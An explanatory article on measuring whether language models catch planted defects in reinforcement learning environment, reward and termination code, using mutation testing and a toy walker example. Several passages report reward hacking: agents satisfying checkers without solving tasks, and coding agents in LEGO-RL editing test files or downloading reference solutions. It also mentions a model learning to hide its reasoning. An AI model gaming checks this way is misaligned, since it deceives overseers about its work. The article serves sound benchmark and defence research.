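# Measuring whether language models detect planted defects in reinforcement learning environment and reward code

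## What is environment code, and why test a reviewer by planting errors in it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent acts inside an environment, a second program that returns an observation, a reward and an end-of-episode signal after each action. The environment defines the task, so if it rewards the wrong actions or returns misleading observations, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour without any crash or warning.

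A language model can review environment code for errors. To measure how well it does this, an experimenter plants a known error in working code, asks the model to review the code and checks whether its report names the error. The experimenter also has the model review clean copies of the same code to measure how often it reports errors that are not there. The method comes from mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to judge test suites. No published benchmark seems to do all of this for the code that computes rewards, observations and episode endings, although no exhaustive search has confirmed this.

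### The agent–environment loop

*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual reinforcement learning loop. At time step t, the agent perceives the state s_t, takes an action a_t, receives a reward r_t and moves to the next state s_{t+1}. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The examples below use γ = 1, so the return is a plain sum.

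Most researchers write environments to a common interface. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes how OpenAI Gym became the de facto standard and how Gymnasium succeeded it. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, and the library's reference page, *Env*, lists the two most important functions. `reset()` puts the environment in a starting state. `step()` takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, two signals for the end of the episode, and a dictionary of diagnostic information.

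Here is a small environment in that style, without the diagnostic dictionary. A walker stands on a row of cells numbered 0 to 10 and tries to reach cell 10.

```python
class Walk:
    def reset(self):
        self.pos, self.steps = 5, 0
        return self.observe()

    def observe(self):
        return self.pos / 10

    def step(self, action):          # -1 is left, +1 is right
        self.pos = min(max(self.pos + action, 0), 10)
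        self.steps += 1
        terminated = self.pos == 10
        truncated = self.steps >= 50
        reward = -1 + (10 if terminated else 0)
        return self.observe(), reward, terminated, truncated
```

The walker starts at cell 5, and the code clips its position so that it cannot leave the row. One line of observation code divides the position by 10, and the agent receives only that value. The reward code subtracts 1 for every step and adds 10 for reaching cell 10. Five steps to the right earn −5 + 10 = 5, and no other route earns more, because every detour adds steps.

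The two end signals differ in meaning. Termination ends an episode because the task reached an end state, here cell 10. Truncation ends it because of an outside limit, here 50 steps. (In Gymnasium the limit often sits in a separate wrapper around the environment; the example keeps it inside for brevity.) The difference matters to the learning algorithm. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the return the agent can expect from it, by bootstrapping: they add the reward just received to their current estimate for the next state. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target as

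target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × value of next state.

After termination the agent can receive no more reward, so the second term is zero. Truncation cuts off an episode that would have produced more reward, so the term stays.

Suppose the walker steps from cell 8 to cell 9 on its fiftieth step and the algorithm's estimates are accurate. One more step would have earned −1 + 10 = 9, so the correct target is −1 + 9 = 8. If the environment wrongly returned the time limit as a termination, the target would be −1, and the agent would learn a negative value for a step towards the goal.

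The right answer also depends on what the designer intended. If a time limit is part of the task, reaching it counts as termination, and the observation must include the time remaining. The 50-step limit in the example is only a practical cap, and the walker does not observe it.

Programmers often get this wrong. Gym used to return a single `done` signal for both endings, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that most users treated the two as identical. It also reports that, in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, handled the distinction correctly.

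### Why errors here are hard to notice

If a programmer types +1 instead of −1 in the reward line of the example, the direct route earns 15, and a walker that pushes left against cell 0 until time runs out earns 50. The program still runs, the agent learns, and the average return climbs during training, as a person watching the curve would hope. A simple test would expose the mistake, but only if someone had written down that the direct route should earn 5, and usually nobody has. The reward code is often the only exact record of what the designer wanted, so there is nothing to compare it with.

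Well-known environments have contained defects of this kind. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* says that the MuJoCo environments, a set of simulated robots that learn to walk, run or swim, appear in "hundreds if not thousands" of academic papers. One of them, a two-legged robot, is supposed to be penalized for violent contact with the ground, but Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* notes that in version 4 the penalty was always 0. The same robot was also rewarded for staying upright on every step, even after it had fallen. By default the episode ends as soon as the robot falls, so this second error affected only the last step, but the maintainers report that fixing it made learning faster. In some environments the diagnostic entry for control cost sometimes held the contact cost instead, so a researcher who looked past the total reward could still have found a wrong number.

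Observation code has also failed silently. In the four-legged Ant environment, the GitHub user JamesKCS (2022) took 10 million random steps and found that all 84 observation entries after the first 27 stayed at zero. Those entries should have contained contact forces. Two earlier reports had described the same fault, and the maintainers had closed both.

In a third case, the code ran two steps in the wrong order. In one mode of AntMaze, where the robot must reach a goal and then continue to a new one, the code moved the goal before it computed the reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics library, the reward was therefore always zero, even when the robot had reached the goal, until a September 2023 release corrected the order. Similar corrections are still being made. The *Gymnasium Release Notes* record that an April 2026 release changed the rain option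 in Taxi, a standard teaching environment, because it had not behaved as documented.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example of a faulty reward. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the course. The game's code worked as written, but it awarded points for hitting targets rather than for progress along the course, so the mistake was using the score as the agent's goal.

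Similar problems arise when the agent is a language model and the reward comes from an automatic checker. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports that an agent could satisfy over 15% of the checkers in one benchmark without the intended solution, and that developers often ship such tasks without a thorough review. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to the reward function. Developers try to keep that reasoning out of the reward because a model trained on it may learn to hide what it is doing. This error was in a training pipeline rather than in environment code, but it also went unnoticed, long enough to affect two other Claude models.

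### Mutation testing

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem. When a program passes all its tests, either the program is right or the tests are weak, and you can't tell which from the result alone. In a 1971 student paper, Richard Lipton proposed adding errors to the program on purpose and checking whether any test fails. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) brought the idea to a wide audience.

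Jia and Harman describe the standard procedure in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*. A mutation operator is a rule for making one small change to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or" in a condition. The changed copy is called a mutant. The original program must first pass every test. The engineer then runs the same tests on each mutant. If any test gives a different result than it did on the original, the mutant is killed; otherwise it survives. Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, cannot be killed because their change does not affect the program's output. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent.

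The walker shows how this works. Take three mutants:

- The step reward is +1 instead of −1.
- The code no longer stops the walker at cell 0, so it can reach negative positions.
- The termination line reads `self.pos >= 10` instead of `self.pos == 10`.

Suppose the only test walks five steps to the right and checks that the rewards add up to 5. It kills the mutant with the changed sign, where the rewards add up to 15. The mutant without the lower limit survives because the direct route never goes near cell 0. The third mutant is equivalent to the original code, since the clipping line already keeps the position from exceeding 10, so it is left out of the mutation score, which is 1 out of 2. A second test that walks six steps to the left and expects an observation of 0 would get −0.1 from the mutant without the lower limit and raise the score to 2 out of 2.

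The equivalent mutant was easy to spot here, but no algorithm can do it for every program, because the equivalence of two programs is undecidable in general. Baldwin and Sayward looked for partial solutions in *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations* (1979), a year after the founding paper.

Small changes can stand in for real mistakes only if two assumptions hold. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write programs that are nearly right. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state that if P is the program and f the function it should compute, then either P or some program Q "close" to P computes f. Under this hypothesis, mutation testing can show that P is correct. Suppose P agrees with f on every test input, and the tests distinguish P from every close program that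 is not equivalent to it. If a close program Q computes f, then Q also agrees with P on every test input, so the tests cannot distinguish them. Q must therefore be equivalent to P, which means P also computes f.

There are far too many programs close to the correct one to try them all. The second assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests which catch simple errors also catch most complex ones, so mutants with a single change are enough. The evidence for this is fairly good, though limited. Jia and Harman describe experiments by Jeff Offutt on three programs, in which tests built to kill the single-change mutants also killed over 99% of the mutants with two or three changes.

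### From a test suite to a reviewer

Mutation testing evaluates a set of tests, including in the version that Tambon and colleagues built for reinforcement learning. Their mutants are faulty training set-ups, and the test cases being scored are environments in which the trained agents run. A mutant counts as detected when its agents earn rewards that differ statistically from those of agents trained without the fault.

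Here the planted errors test a reviewer that reads code and gives an opinion. Some software teams did something similar in the 1970s. They added known bugs to a program at random, asked a human tester to find them, and used the share the tester missed to estimate how many real bugs remained. Replacing the human tester with a language model changes that method only slightly. Testing a language model this way differs more from mutation testing, in two ways.

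Mutation testing has no need to count false alarms. Since the original program must pass every test before the mutants run, a suite that objects to correct code never gets as far as a score. Nothing imposes that condition on a reviewer. A model that reports a defect in every file will "find" every planted defect and be useless, and only clean code can show this. Each planted defect therefore needs a counterpart, the reference version, which is the code before the change. There are four possible outcomes:

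| | Model reports a defect | Model reports no defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Code with a planted defect** | Hit, if the report names the planted defect | Miss |
| **Reference version** | False alarm | Correct pass |

If the planted defect is a step reward of +1 for the walker, the model scores a hit by reporting that the agent earns more by avoiding the goal. If it flags only the 50-step limit, it has missed the defect. On the reference version, a warning that the walker might overshoot cell 10 and never terminate is a false alarm, because the clipping line prevents the overshoot.

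The two assumptions also have less support here. The coupling effect is a claim about test data. A test that runs a piece of code can expose many different faults in it, whereas a reader who recognises a wrong sign may still overlook two correct lines in the wrong order. It is an open empirical question whether reviewers who are good at finding simple defects are also good at finding complex ones. The competent programmer hypothesis fits some environment errors well, such as the one in AntMaze, where a single reordering would have corrected the code. It fits the boat race badly, because no small edit to the scoring code would turn that game into the race its trainers had in mind. Planted defects are therefore a better model of mistakes in implementing a design than of choosing the wrong goal.

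Errors in the answer key also do more damage than they do in mutation testing. If the planted defects include the `>=` mutant, the experimenter records a miss for a model that correctly finds nothing wrong and a hit for one that objects to the harmless change. The reference versions, which are supposed to be clean, may also contain real defects. If an experimenter had used version 4 of the two-legged robot as clean code, a model that pointed out the missing contact penalty would have been right, but the experimenter would have recorded a false alarm.

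## Which defects should be planted?

No published survey seems to count the errors that programmers make in reward, observation and termination code, so an experimenter has to compile a list of defects from work on related problems. Researchers have classified faults in the programs that train agents and turned some of these faults into mutation operators. Others have recorded how rewards went wrong while they trained language models, or studied the mistakes in reward code that language models wrote.

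### Catalogues of real faults

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, made the first attempt to classify faults in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy or the value estimates. They collected 329 answered questions from Stack Overflow and 432 closed bug reports and other issues from the GitHub pages of four software frameworks. They extracted 27 faults from these items and sorted them into 11 types.

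Three of the types concern the environment: not stepping it at the right time, missing the terminal state, and not resetting it between episodes. Of 19 developers and researchers who answered a survey, 37% had encountered the first, 58% the second and 63% the third. But these are mostly mistakes in code that uses an environment, and a benchmark of environment code needs mistakes in the code that defines it.

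The selection rules explain much of this gap. Nikanjam and colleagues removed ordinary programming errors, a category that includes a wrong sign in a reward line. Three survey participants raised problems with defining tasks, rewards and evaluation metrics, but the researchers excluded these as "not directly related to faults in DRL programs". The taxonomy is therefore not evidence that reward errors are rare.

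Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, came closer to environment code. They started from the labels of Nikanjam and colleagues, analysed 2,787 posts, and focused on developers who use an existing learning library instead of writing the algorithm themselves. Their taxonomy has 48 fault types, including incorrectly set end-of-episode flags, observations that lack information the agent needs, and reward functions that ignore some of what an agent might do.

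One of their reward faults is subtle enough to deserve a place in a benchmark. Programmers often add small extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal, a practice called reward shaping. A safe way to do this is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, the extra rewards in an episode add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every terminal state has potential zero, all episodes that start in the same state and terminate receive the same total, so shaping does not favour one ending over another. If the programmer forgets to set those potentials to zero, the agent earns more for ending in a state with a high potential, which might be a trap right beside the goal.

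### From faults to mutation operators

Tambon and colleagues drew on the taxonomy of Nikanjam and colleagues, and on earlier operators for deep learning, to build their tool RLMutation. It has 11 operators in three groups:

- The environment group has four operators. One adds random noise to the reward, two return a next state and reward that do not belong to the agent's action, and one returns the state and reward of the previous step again.
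- The agent group has five. They drop the discount factor, put rewards in the wrong order, stop updating the observed state, lose the terminal state, or use a wrong loss function.
- The policy group has two, which replace the activation function or the optimizer of the agent's neural network.

The operator that repeats the previous step is especially useful here, because real code can do the same by accident and the agent often copes. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 agents for each combination of two environments and three learning algorithms. Even with the fault active on every training step, a statistical test on the agents' rewards detected it in only two of the six combinations. The test detected reward noise in one combination and the mismatched states in all six. (Some of the failures to detect a fault may mean only that the test had too little statistical power.)

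These operators change data while the program runs, whereas programmers make mistakes in the code itself. A programmer would not accidentally write code that returns a random state, and a reviewing model would notice it immediately. An experimenter therefore has to turn each operator into a believable code edit, such as a line that reads the observation before the state changes.

Thomas and colleagues derived 15 operators from their 48 fault types and implemented eight. All eight alter training settings, such as the discount factor, the number of training episodes or the minimum rate of exploration, and none edits an environment. They left out "make reward sparse", which would reward the agent only rarely, because applying it requires knowing how each environment computes its reward. They also left out the operators that remove normalisation (the rescaling of numbers to a standard range),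 because these make no sense where actions are discrete or observations were never normalised. They derived no operators from the part of their taxonomy that covers end-of-episode flags and state representation.

These reasons make sense for a general tool, which should run on any environment without extra work, but not for a benchmark whose author chooses the environments in advance and can adapt each change by hand. The omitted reward and observation operators are good candidates for such a benchmark.

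*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) bases its planned malfunctions partly on Nikanjam's taxonomy and RLMutation. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) applies RLMutation's approach to the data that an environment and a training program exchange. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha and Rajendran, 2024) instead presents a tool that searches the records of a training run for symptoms of faults.

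### Failures in training language model agents

Language model agents that repair software are usually rewarded based on test results. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such agents. Each agent receives a code repository and a problem description, edits the code, and earns 1 if a checking program accepts the result and 0 otherwise. During development, the team found six ways this reward stopped measuring the agent's work.

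| Failure | Incidence before the defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Collapse the history into one entry while the agent works |
| Agent downloads the reference solution | 1.9% | Block outgoing network traffic |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo edits to them |
| Grader applies the reference solution itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
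| Grader needs network access | Not measured | Package everything the grader needs |
| Repository is only partly built | Not measured | Report a failed setup instead of a reward of zero |

The rates show how often each failure occurred in one team's system, so they do not measure how often programmers leave such gaps. The table is still useful for planting defects, because an experimenter can recreate most of the failures by deleting the corresponding defence. If the code no longer undoes edits to the test files, for example, an agent can earn the reward by weakening a test. The reviewing model then has to notice that a step is missing from code in which every remaining line is correct.

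Du and colleagues also had a silent off-by-one error in their training code. Their model sends each token, a short piece of text, through a few of its many subnetworks, and a feature of the training program is meant to repeat the same choices later. An early version of this feature was one position out, so each token went through the subnetworks chosen for its neighbour. The program appeared to work normally, but the probabilities it computed in training had a correlation of only 0.75 with those from the original run, compared with 0.995 when the team switched the feature off and 0.999 when it worked correctly.

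### Errors in reward code written by language models

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions, mainly for small grid worlds in which an agent must, for instance, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Two kinds of error recurred. In reward flooding, the rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In semantic or API misunderstanding, the code uses the environment's interface incorrectly, for example by using the wrong number for an action. A third problem, extra rewards too small to guide the agent, was rarer and harder to identify.

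One generated reward function gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. In the same grid world, Wang and colleagues trained agents with five generated reward functions, using five random seeds for each. The choice of function accounted for 96% of the variation in success, with a confidence interval from 66% to 100%. On a harder task the estimate was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%. The size of the effect therefore varies, but a faulty reward function can matter more than luck in training.

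Whether models misunderstood the interface depended on the instructions. When the prompt described every action and data field, the team's checks found no undocumented fields or invalid action numbers in the reward functions they evaluated from three models. A planted wrong action number is therefore realistic in code written with poor documentation, but less so in code that a recent model wrote from a full description. Reward flooding is a more robust choice and is easy to plant, often just by deleting the check that stops a bonus from being awarded more than once.

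### A catalogue for environment code

The catalogue below combines these sources with the kinds of faults that users and maintainers have found in Gymnasium and related libraries. Each entry gives one small edit and what an observer would expect to see during training.

Reward code:

| Defect | Code change | Expected symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | `reward = -1 + bonus` becomes `reward = 1 + bonus` | Return rises while the agent puts off the goal |
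| Wrong scale | `bonus = 10` becomes `bonus = 0.1` | Agent learns slowly or settles for a lesser reward |
| Missing term | `reward = -1 + bonus` becomes `reward = bonus` | Agent reaches the goal by needless detours |
| Bonus paid repeatedly | `if at_key and not paid:` becomes `if at_key:` | High return, but few completed tasks |

The same edit can be serious in one environment and nearly harmless in another. If the walker's bonus for reaching cell 10 falls from 10 to 1, the direct route earns −4 but is still the best. In a treasure hunt that Rachum and colleagues plan to use, cutting the large treasure from 10 to 1.5 makes it worthwhile to stay near the small ones. A missing step cost can also go unnoticed, because an algorithm with a discount factor below 1 already prefers to collect the bonus early.

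The symptom of a repeated bonus is visible only if success is measured separately from reward. Wang and colleagues automatically flagged runs with a mean reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. Walking and running tasks have no yes-or-no criterion for success, so their recorded success rate was always zero and the rule raised a false alarm in every round.

Observation code:

| Defect | Code change | Expected symptom |
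|---|---|---|
| Stale value | `obs = self.observe()` moves above the line that updates the state | Agent reacts one step late |
| Swapped fields | `[x, y]` becomes `[y, x]` | An agent trained on the old order fails; a new one may learn normally |
| Wrong normalisation | `pos / 10` becomes `pos / 100` | Slower learning |
| Leaked answer | `[pos]` becomes `[pos, hidden_goal]` | Agent does well in training and badly once the extra value is gone |

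Observation defects are the least likely to show up in a learning curve. If a defect swaps the x and y inputs, an agent trained only on the swapped order can learn the task just as well, because a neural network has no built-in rule about which input is which. A defect that leaks the answer into the observation even improves the curve. For coding agents, the equivalent is a repository history that contains the solution.

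Termination code:

| Defect | Code change | Expected symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one bound | `steps >= 50` becomes `steps > 50` | Episodes last one step too long |
| End never signalled | `terminated = pos == 10` becomes `terminated = False` | Every episode runs to the time limit |
| Truncation reported as termination | The final `terminated, truncated` becomes `terminated or truncated, False` | Wrong value estimates where time ran out |

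An off-by-one error in a time limit is barely noticeable, but the same error in the check for whether the agent has reached the goal can make the task impossible.

### Four mutants of the walker

The four mutants below each change one thing in the reference version of the walker from the previous section, to show how differently these defects behave.

- Flipped step cost: the reward line starts with 1 instead of −1.
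- Impossible goal: the termination line reads `self.pos > 10` instead of `self.pos == 10`.
- Stale observation: `step()` reads the observation before it moves the walker, and returns that old value.
- Mislabelled time limit: the last line returns `terminated or truncated` as the termination signal and `False` as the truncation signal.

The next table gives the return for three behaviors: walking straight to cell 10, wasting time to arrive there exactly on step 50, and never going there.

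| Version | Straight to cell 10 | Arrive on step 50 | Never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 5 | −40 | −50 |
| Flipped step cost | 15 | 60 | 50 |
| Impossible goal | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Stale observation | 5 | −40 | −50 |
| Mislabelled time limit | 5 | −40 | −50 |

With the flipped step cost, an agent earns the highest return, 60, by collecting the step reward 50 times and reaching the goal exactly on step 50 for the bonus. To arrive on that step, it has to push against the wall at cell 0 an odd number of times. The best agent therefore still reaches the goal every time, so checking only the success rate would not reveal the defect.

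The impossible goal is the easiest defect to notice in training. The code clips the position so that it never exceeds 10, which means no episode terminates, no policy earns the bonus, and every policy gets −50. Replacing the whole condition with `terminated = False` would have the same effect, so a test suite could not distinguish the two mutants. `False` is much easier for a reader to notice, though, because `> 10` looks like a sensible condition unless the reader remembers the clipping two lines above. Including both in a benchmark lets its author measure how much the wording of a defect affects detection.

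The stale observation leaves all the returns unchanged. On the direct route the agent should see 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, but it sees 0.5 twice and is one cell behind from then on. The delay does not harm the agent here, because moving right is the best action in every cell. In an environment where the agent has to stop or turn at the right moment, the same edit could ruin its behaviour.

The mislabelled time limit also leaves the returns unchanged and damages only what the agent learns from them. The error affects only episodes that run out of time. A trained walker reaches the goal in five steps and never runs out of time, but a walker that moves at random, as many agents do at first, runs out in about half of its episodes. The defect therefore does harm early in training and disappears from the data of any agent that learns the task despite it.

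The location of this edit affects how many defects it causes. If the experimenter had written the time limit into the line that computes `terminated`, the walker would also have received the bonus of 10 for running out of time, because the reward line uses the same variable. Never arriving would then have earned −40 instead of −50. The edit would have caused two defects, and the answer key would have had to accept a report of either.

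### Fixed rules or freely written defects?

An experimenter can produce mutants by applying fixed operators or by asking a language model to write defects freely. Fixed operators are better for scale and repeatability. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) took correct solutions to 974 short Python problems and made one change at a time, such as swapping an operator, shifting an index by one or dropping a condition. It kept only mutants that failed a test the original passed, which left 7,358 defects in 726 problems, about ten for each. Anyone who applies the same operators to the same code gets the same mutants. The experimenter can also list every place where an operator applies, so it is clear what a detection rate for flipped signs, for example, covers.

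General-purpose operators, however, miss many of the defects that occur in environments. The standard set for Python in *MIST-RL* (2026) includes flipping a sign and changing `<` to `<=`. Operators like these can produce the walker's flipped step cost and its impossible goal. They cannot produce the stale observation, which requires moving a line, or the mislabelled time limit, which requires knowing what the two end signals mean. They would also miss an ordering error like the one in AntMaze. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) concludes from earlier studies of deep learning that operators designed for a field can be more informative than conventional ones. The catalogue above can supply such operators. For example, once someone has written down the rule "report every time limit as a termination", it can be applied as mechanically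 as a sign flip.

A language model can write defects that are not on any predefined list. It can spread a defect over several lines and match the style of the surrounding code, and the results can look realistic. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), an expert judged 27 of 30 injected defects plausible in production machine learning code. But plausible defects are not necessarily representative. Without restrictions, a model will write the errors it produces most readily, and nobody knows which ones it leaves out. A second run will usually produce a different set, so other researchers need the saved code to repeat the experiment. A reviewing model might also find errors unusually easy or hard to detect if it or a closely related model wrote them, which would distort comparisons between models.

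A combined approach, in which the experimenter fixes how many defects of each type to plant and a language model chooses the place and writes the edit, keeps most of the advantages. Saving each edit as a diff, a record of the changed lines, makes the set reusable. None of the sources shows how common each type is in real environment code, so equal numbers per type are a reasonable start, and detection rates for each type will be more informative than one overall rate. A second set with the same mix of types, made only with fixed operators and scored separately, would show whether more realistic defects are harder to find.

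## How do you show that a planted change is a defect?

An edit from the catalogue belongs in a benchmark only if it makes the code wrong, so the answer key has to exclude harmless edits such as the walker's `>=` mutant.

Simple automatic filters remove only the most obvious changes that aren't defects. The mutation engine in *MIST-RL*, for example, checks that a changed constant differs from the original value, but this would not catch a change involving `>=` that has no effect on behavior. In environment code, an edit can also change the reward on every step and still leave the task unchanged, so the experimenter has to decide what kind of difference counts as a defect.

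### Four kinds of difference

A mutant can differ from its reference version in four ways:

- Outputs: for some sequence of actions and some random seed, the mutant returns a different observation, reward or end signal.
- Optimal policy: the policies with the highest expected return are different.
- Learned policy: a particular learning algorithm ends up with a policy that behaves differently, by more than a new random seed would explain.
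- Recorded results: the returns, episode lengths or success rates that the experimenter writes down are different.

Five changes to the walker show that these can come apart. The last one is in a logging program rather than in the environment.

| Change | Outputs | Optimal policy | Learned policy | Recorded results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `self.pos >= 10` instead of `==` | Same | Same | Same | Same |
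| Every reward doubled | Different | Same | Can differ | Different |
| Bonus of 3 for each move right | Different | Different | Can differ | Different |
| Time limit reported as termination | Different | Same | Can differ | Same unless the policy changes |
| Logger omits each episode's first reward | Same | Same | Same | Different |

Doubling the reward can affect learning because larger rewards produce larger updates to a neural network. Thomas and colleagues list both missing and unnecessary reward scaling among the real faults they report.

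Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues make this idea exact for reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They choose something computed from a reward function, such as the return of every episode or the set of optimal policies, and call two reward functions equivalent if the result is the same for both. Two functions that give every episode the same return must share their optimal policies, because the returns determine which policies are best. But functions with the same optimal policies can give different returns. For example, doubling every reward keeps the optimal policies the same but changes any nonzero return.

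Equivalence also depends on how the environment moves the agent. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can assign the same value to every action in one environment and differ almost arbitrarily in another with different dynamics. Termination code is also affected by dynamics. If someone lets the walker move two cells at a time and removes the clipping line, it can go from cell 9 to cell 11, where `>=` ends the episode and `==` does not. An experimenter who reuses a mutant in a modified environment has to check again whether it is equivalent to the original.

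### Reward changes that keep the best policy

The walker's return is 5 for going straight, −40 for arriving on step 50 and −50 for never arriving. Doubling every reward changes these returns to 10, −80 and −100 but keeps their order, as multiplying by any positive factor would.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is riskier. In a task that never ends, every policy collects the constant equally often, so the ranking of policies does not change. But the walker controls how long its episode lasts, so the constant can change the ranking. Adding 2 turns the step reward of −1 into +1, which is the flipped-sign mutant from the previous section.

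Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes, the potential-based shaping from the previous section. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state that is zero in terminal states. The best policy survives because almost everything in the sum of these extra rewards cancels. Take an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The extra reward on step i, discounted by γ^i, is γ^(i+1)Φ(s_{i+1}) − γ^iΦ(s_i). Each potential between the first and the last therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total is

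γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions cannot affect Φ(s₀), which is fixed when the episode starts, but they can affect the other term because they determine where and when the episode ends. Setting Φ to zero in terminal states removes that term, so every episode that terminates gains or loses the same amount.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same number, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions cannot change. Values fall by Φ(s) under any policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal after shaping.

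*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what happens without the condition on terminal states. An agent can enter one of two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the goal with a reward of 0 whenever γ is greater than 10/99.

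For the walker, a natural potential is three times the position, set to zero at the goal:

```python
def potential(pos):
    return 0 if pos == 10 else 3 * pos

reward += potential(self.pos) - potential(old_pos)
```

After the change, each move to the right before the goal earns 3 more, and each move to the left earns 3 less. The direct route returns −10 instead of 5, and a walker that goes back and forth 22 times before heading for the goal returns −54 instead of −39. Both lose exactly 15, the potential of cell 5. The code looks odd because it penalizes success, with the step into the goal now earning −1 + 10 − 27 = −18. A reviewing model that flags this penalty as a defect has raised a false alarm.

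If the programmer forgets to set the terminal potential to zero and leaves Φ(10) = 30, the direct route is still the best, because the walker has only one terminal state and every episode that terminates gains the same 15. The omission becomes a defect that changes the best policy only in an environment with more than one terminal state, such as a goal and a trap.

By contrast, with a plain bonus of 3 for each move right and no extra penalty for moving back, the direct route earns 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. Each loop of one step right and one step left earns 2 − 1 = 1, and 22 loops take 44 steps, which leaves time for the five steps to the goal. The total is 22 + 20 = 42, so the best policy is to loop for 44 steps before going to the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 paper quoted by Klassen, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish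 it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

A bonus that does not come from a potential can still be harmless. Ng and colleagues prove that any such bonus can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, but that may not be the environment being used. With a bonus of b, one loop earns b − 2, so the walker gains from looping only if b is greater than 2. With a bonus of 1.5, the direct route is still the best. An experimenter who plants this kind of defect therefore has to calculate the effect of the specific bonus used.

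Even when shaping preserves the best policy, it affects how an agent learns that policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, or slow it down if the potential is badly chosen, so agents trained with and without it for a limited time may end up with different policies.

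### When is it wrong to report a time limit as termination?

The mislabelled time limit has no effect on the walker's rewards, so the case against it has to come from the value target. The agent sees only its position and therefore has a single estimate for cell 8, however much time is left. Suppose its estimate for cell 9 is already correct, at 9. A move from cell 8 to cell 9 then has a target of 8 before the limit but, as the first section showed, −1 if it falls on step 50 and the environment reports termination. When a fraction p of these moves fall on step 50, the estimate for cell 8 settles near

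8(1 − p) − p = 8 − 9p.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that p depends on how the agent behaves, not on the task. If an agent stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode, one in T of its visits there ends the episode. If it leaves immediately and never returns, none do. The value of a state then seems to change with the agent's behaviour, even though the task has stayed the same.

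If the observation also includes the number of steps left, the conflict disappears, because the agent can keep separate estimates for cell 8 with one step left, where the value is −1, and for cell 8 with two or more steps left, where it is 8. If the task really ends at step 50, termination is the correct signal and −1 is the correct target. Truncation would now be the error, because the learner would add its estimate for cell 9 with no time left. The agent never acts from that state, so no experience would correct the estimate.

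Showing the agent a clock does not settle the matter alone, because the designer may still intend the limit as a practical cap.

| | Agent sees the time left | Agent does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit is part of the task** | Report termination | Observation lacks information the agent needs |
| **Limit is a practical cap** | Report truncation | Report truncation |

Pardo and colleagues showed the difference with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent that could observe the time and treated a limit of 300 steps as the end of the task learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, which is a good policy only if the robot doesn't need to keep moving afterwards. When the learner instead bootstrapped at the limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of only 200. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements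 from bootstrapping at time limits, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the limit more often.

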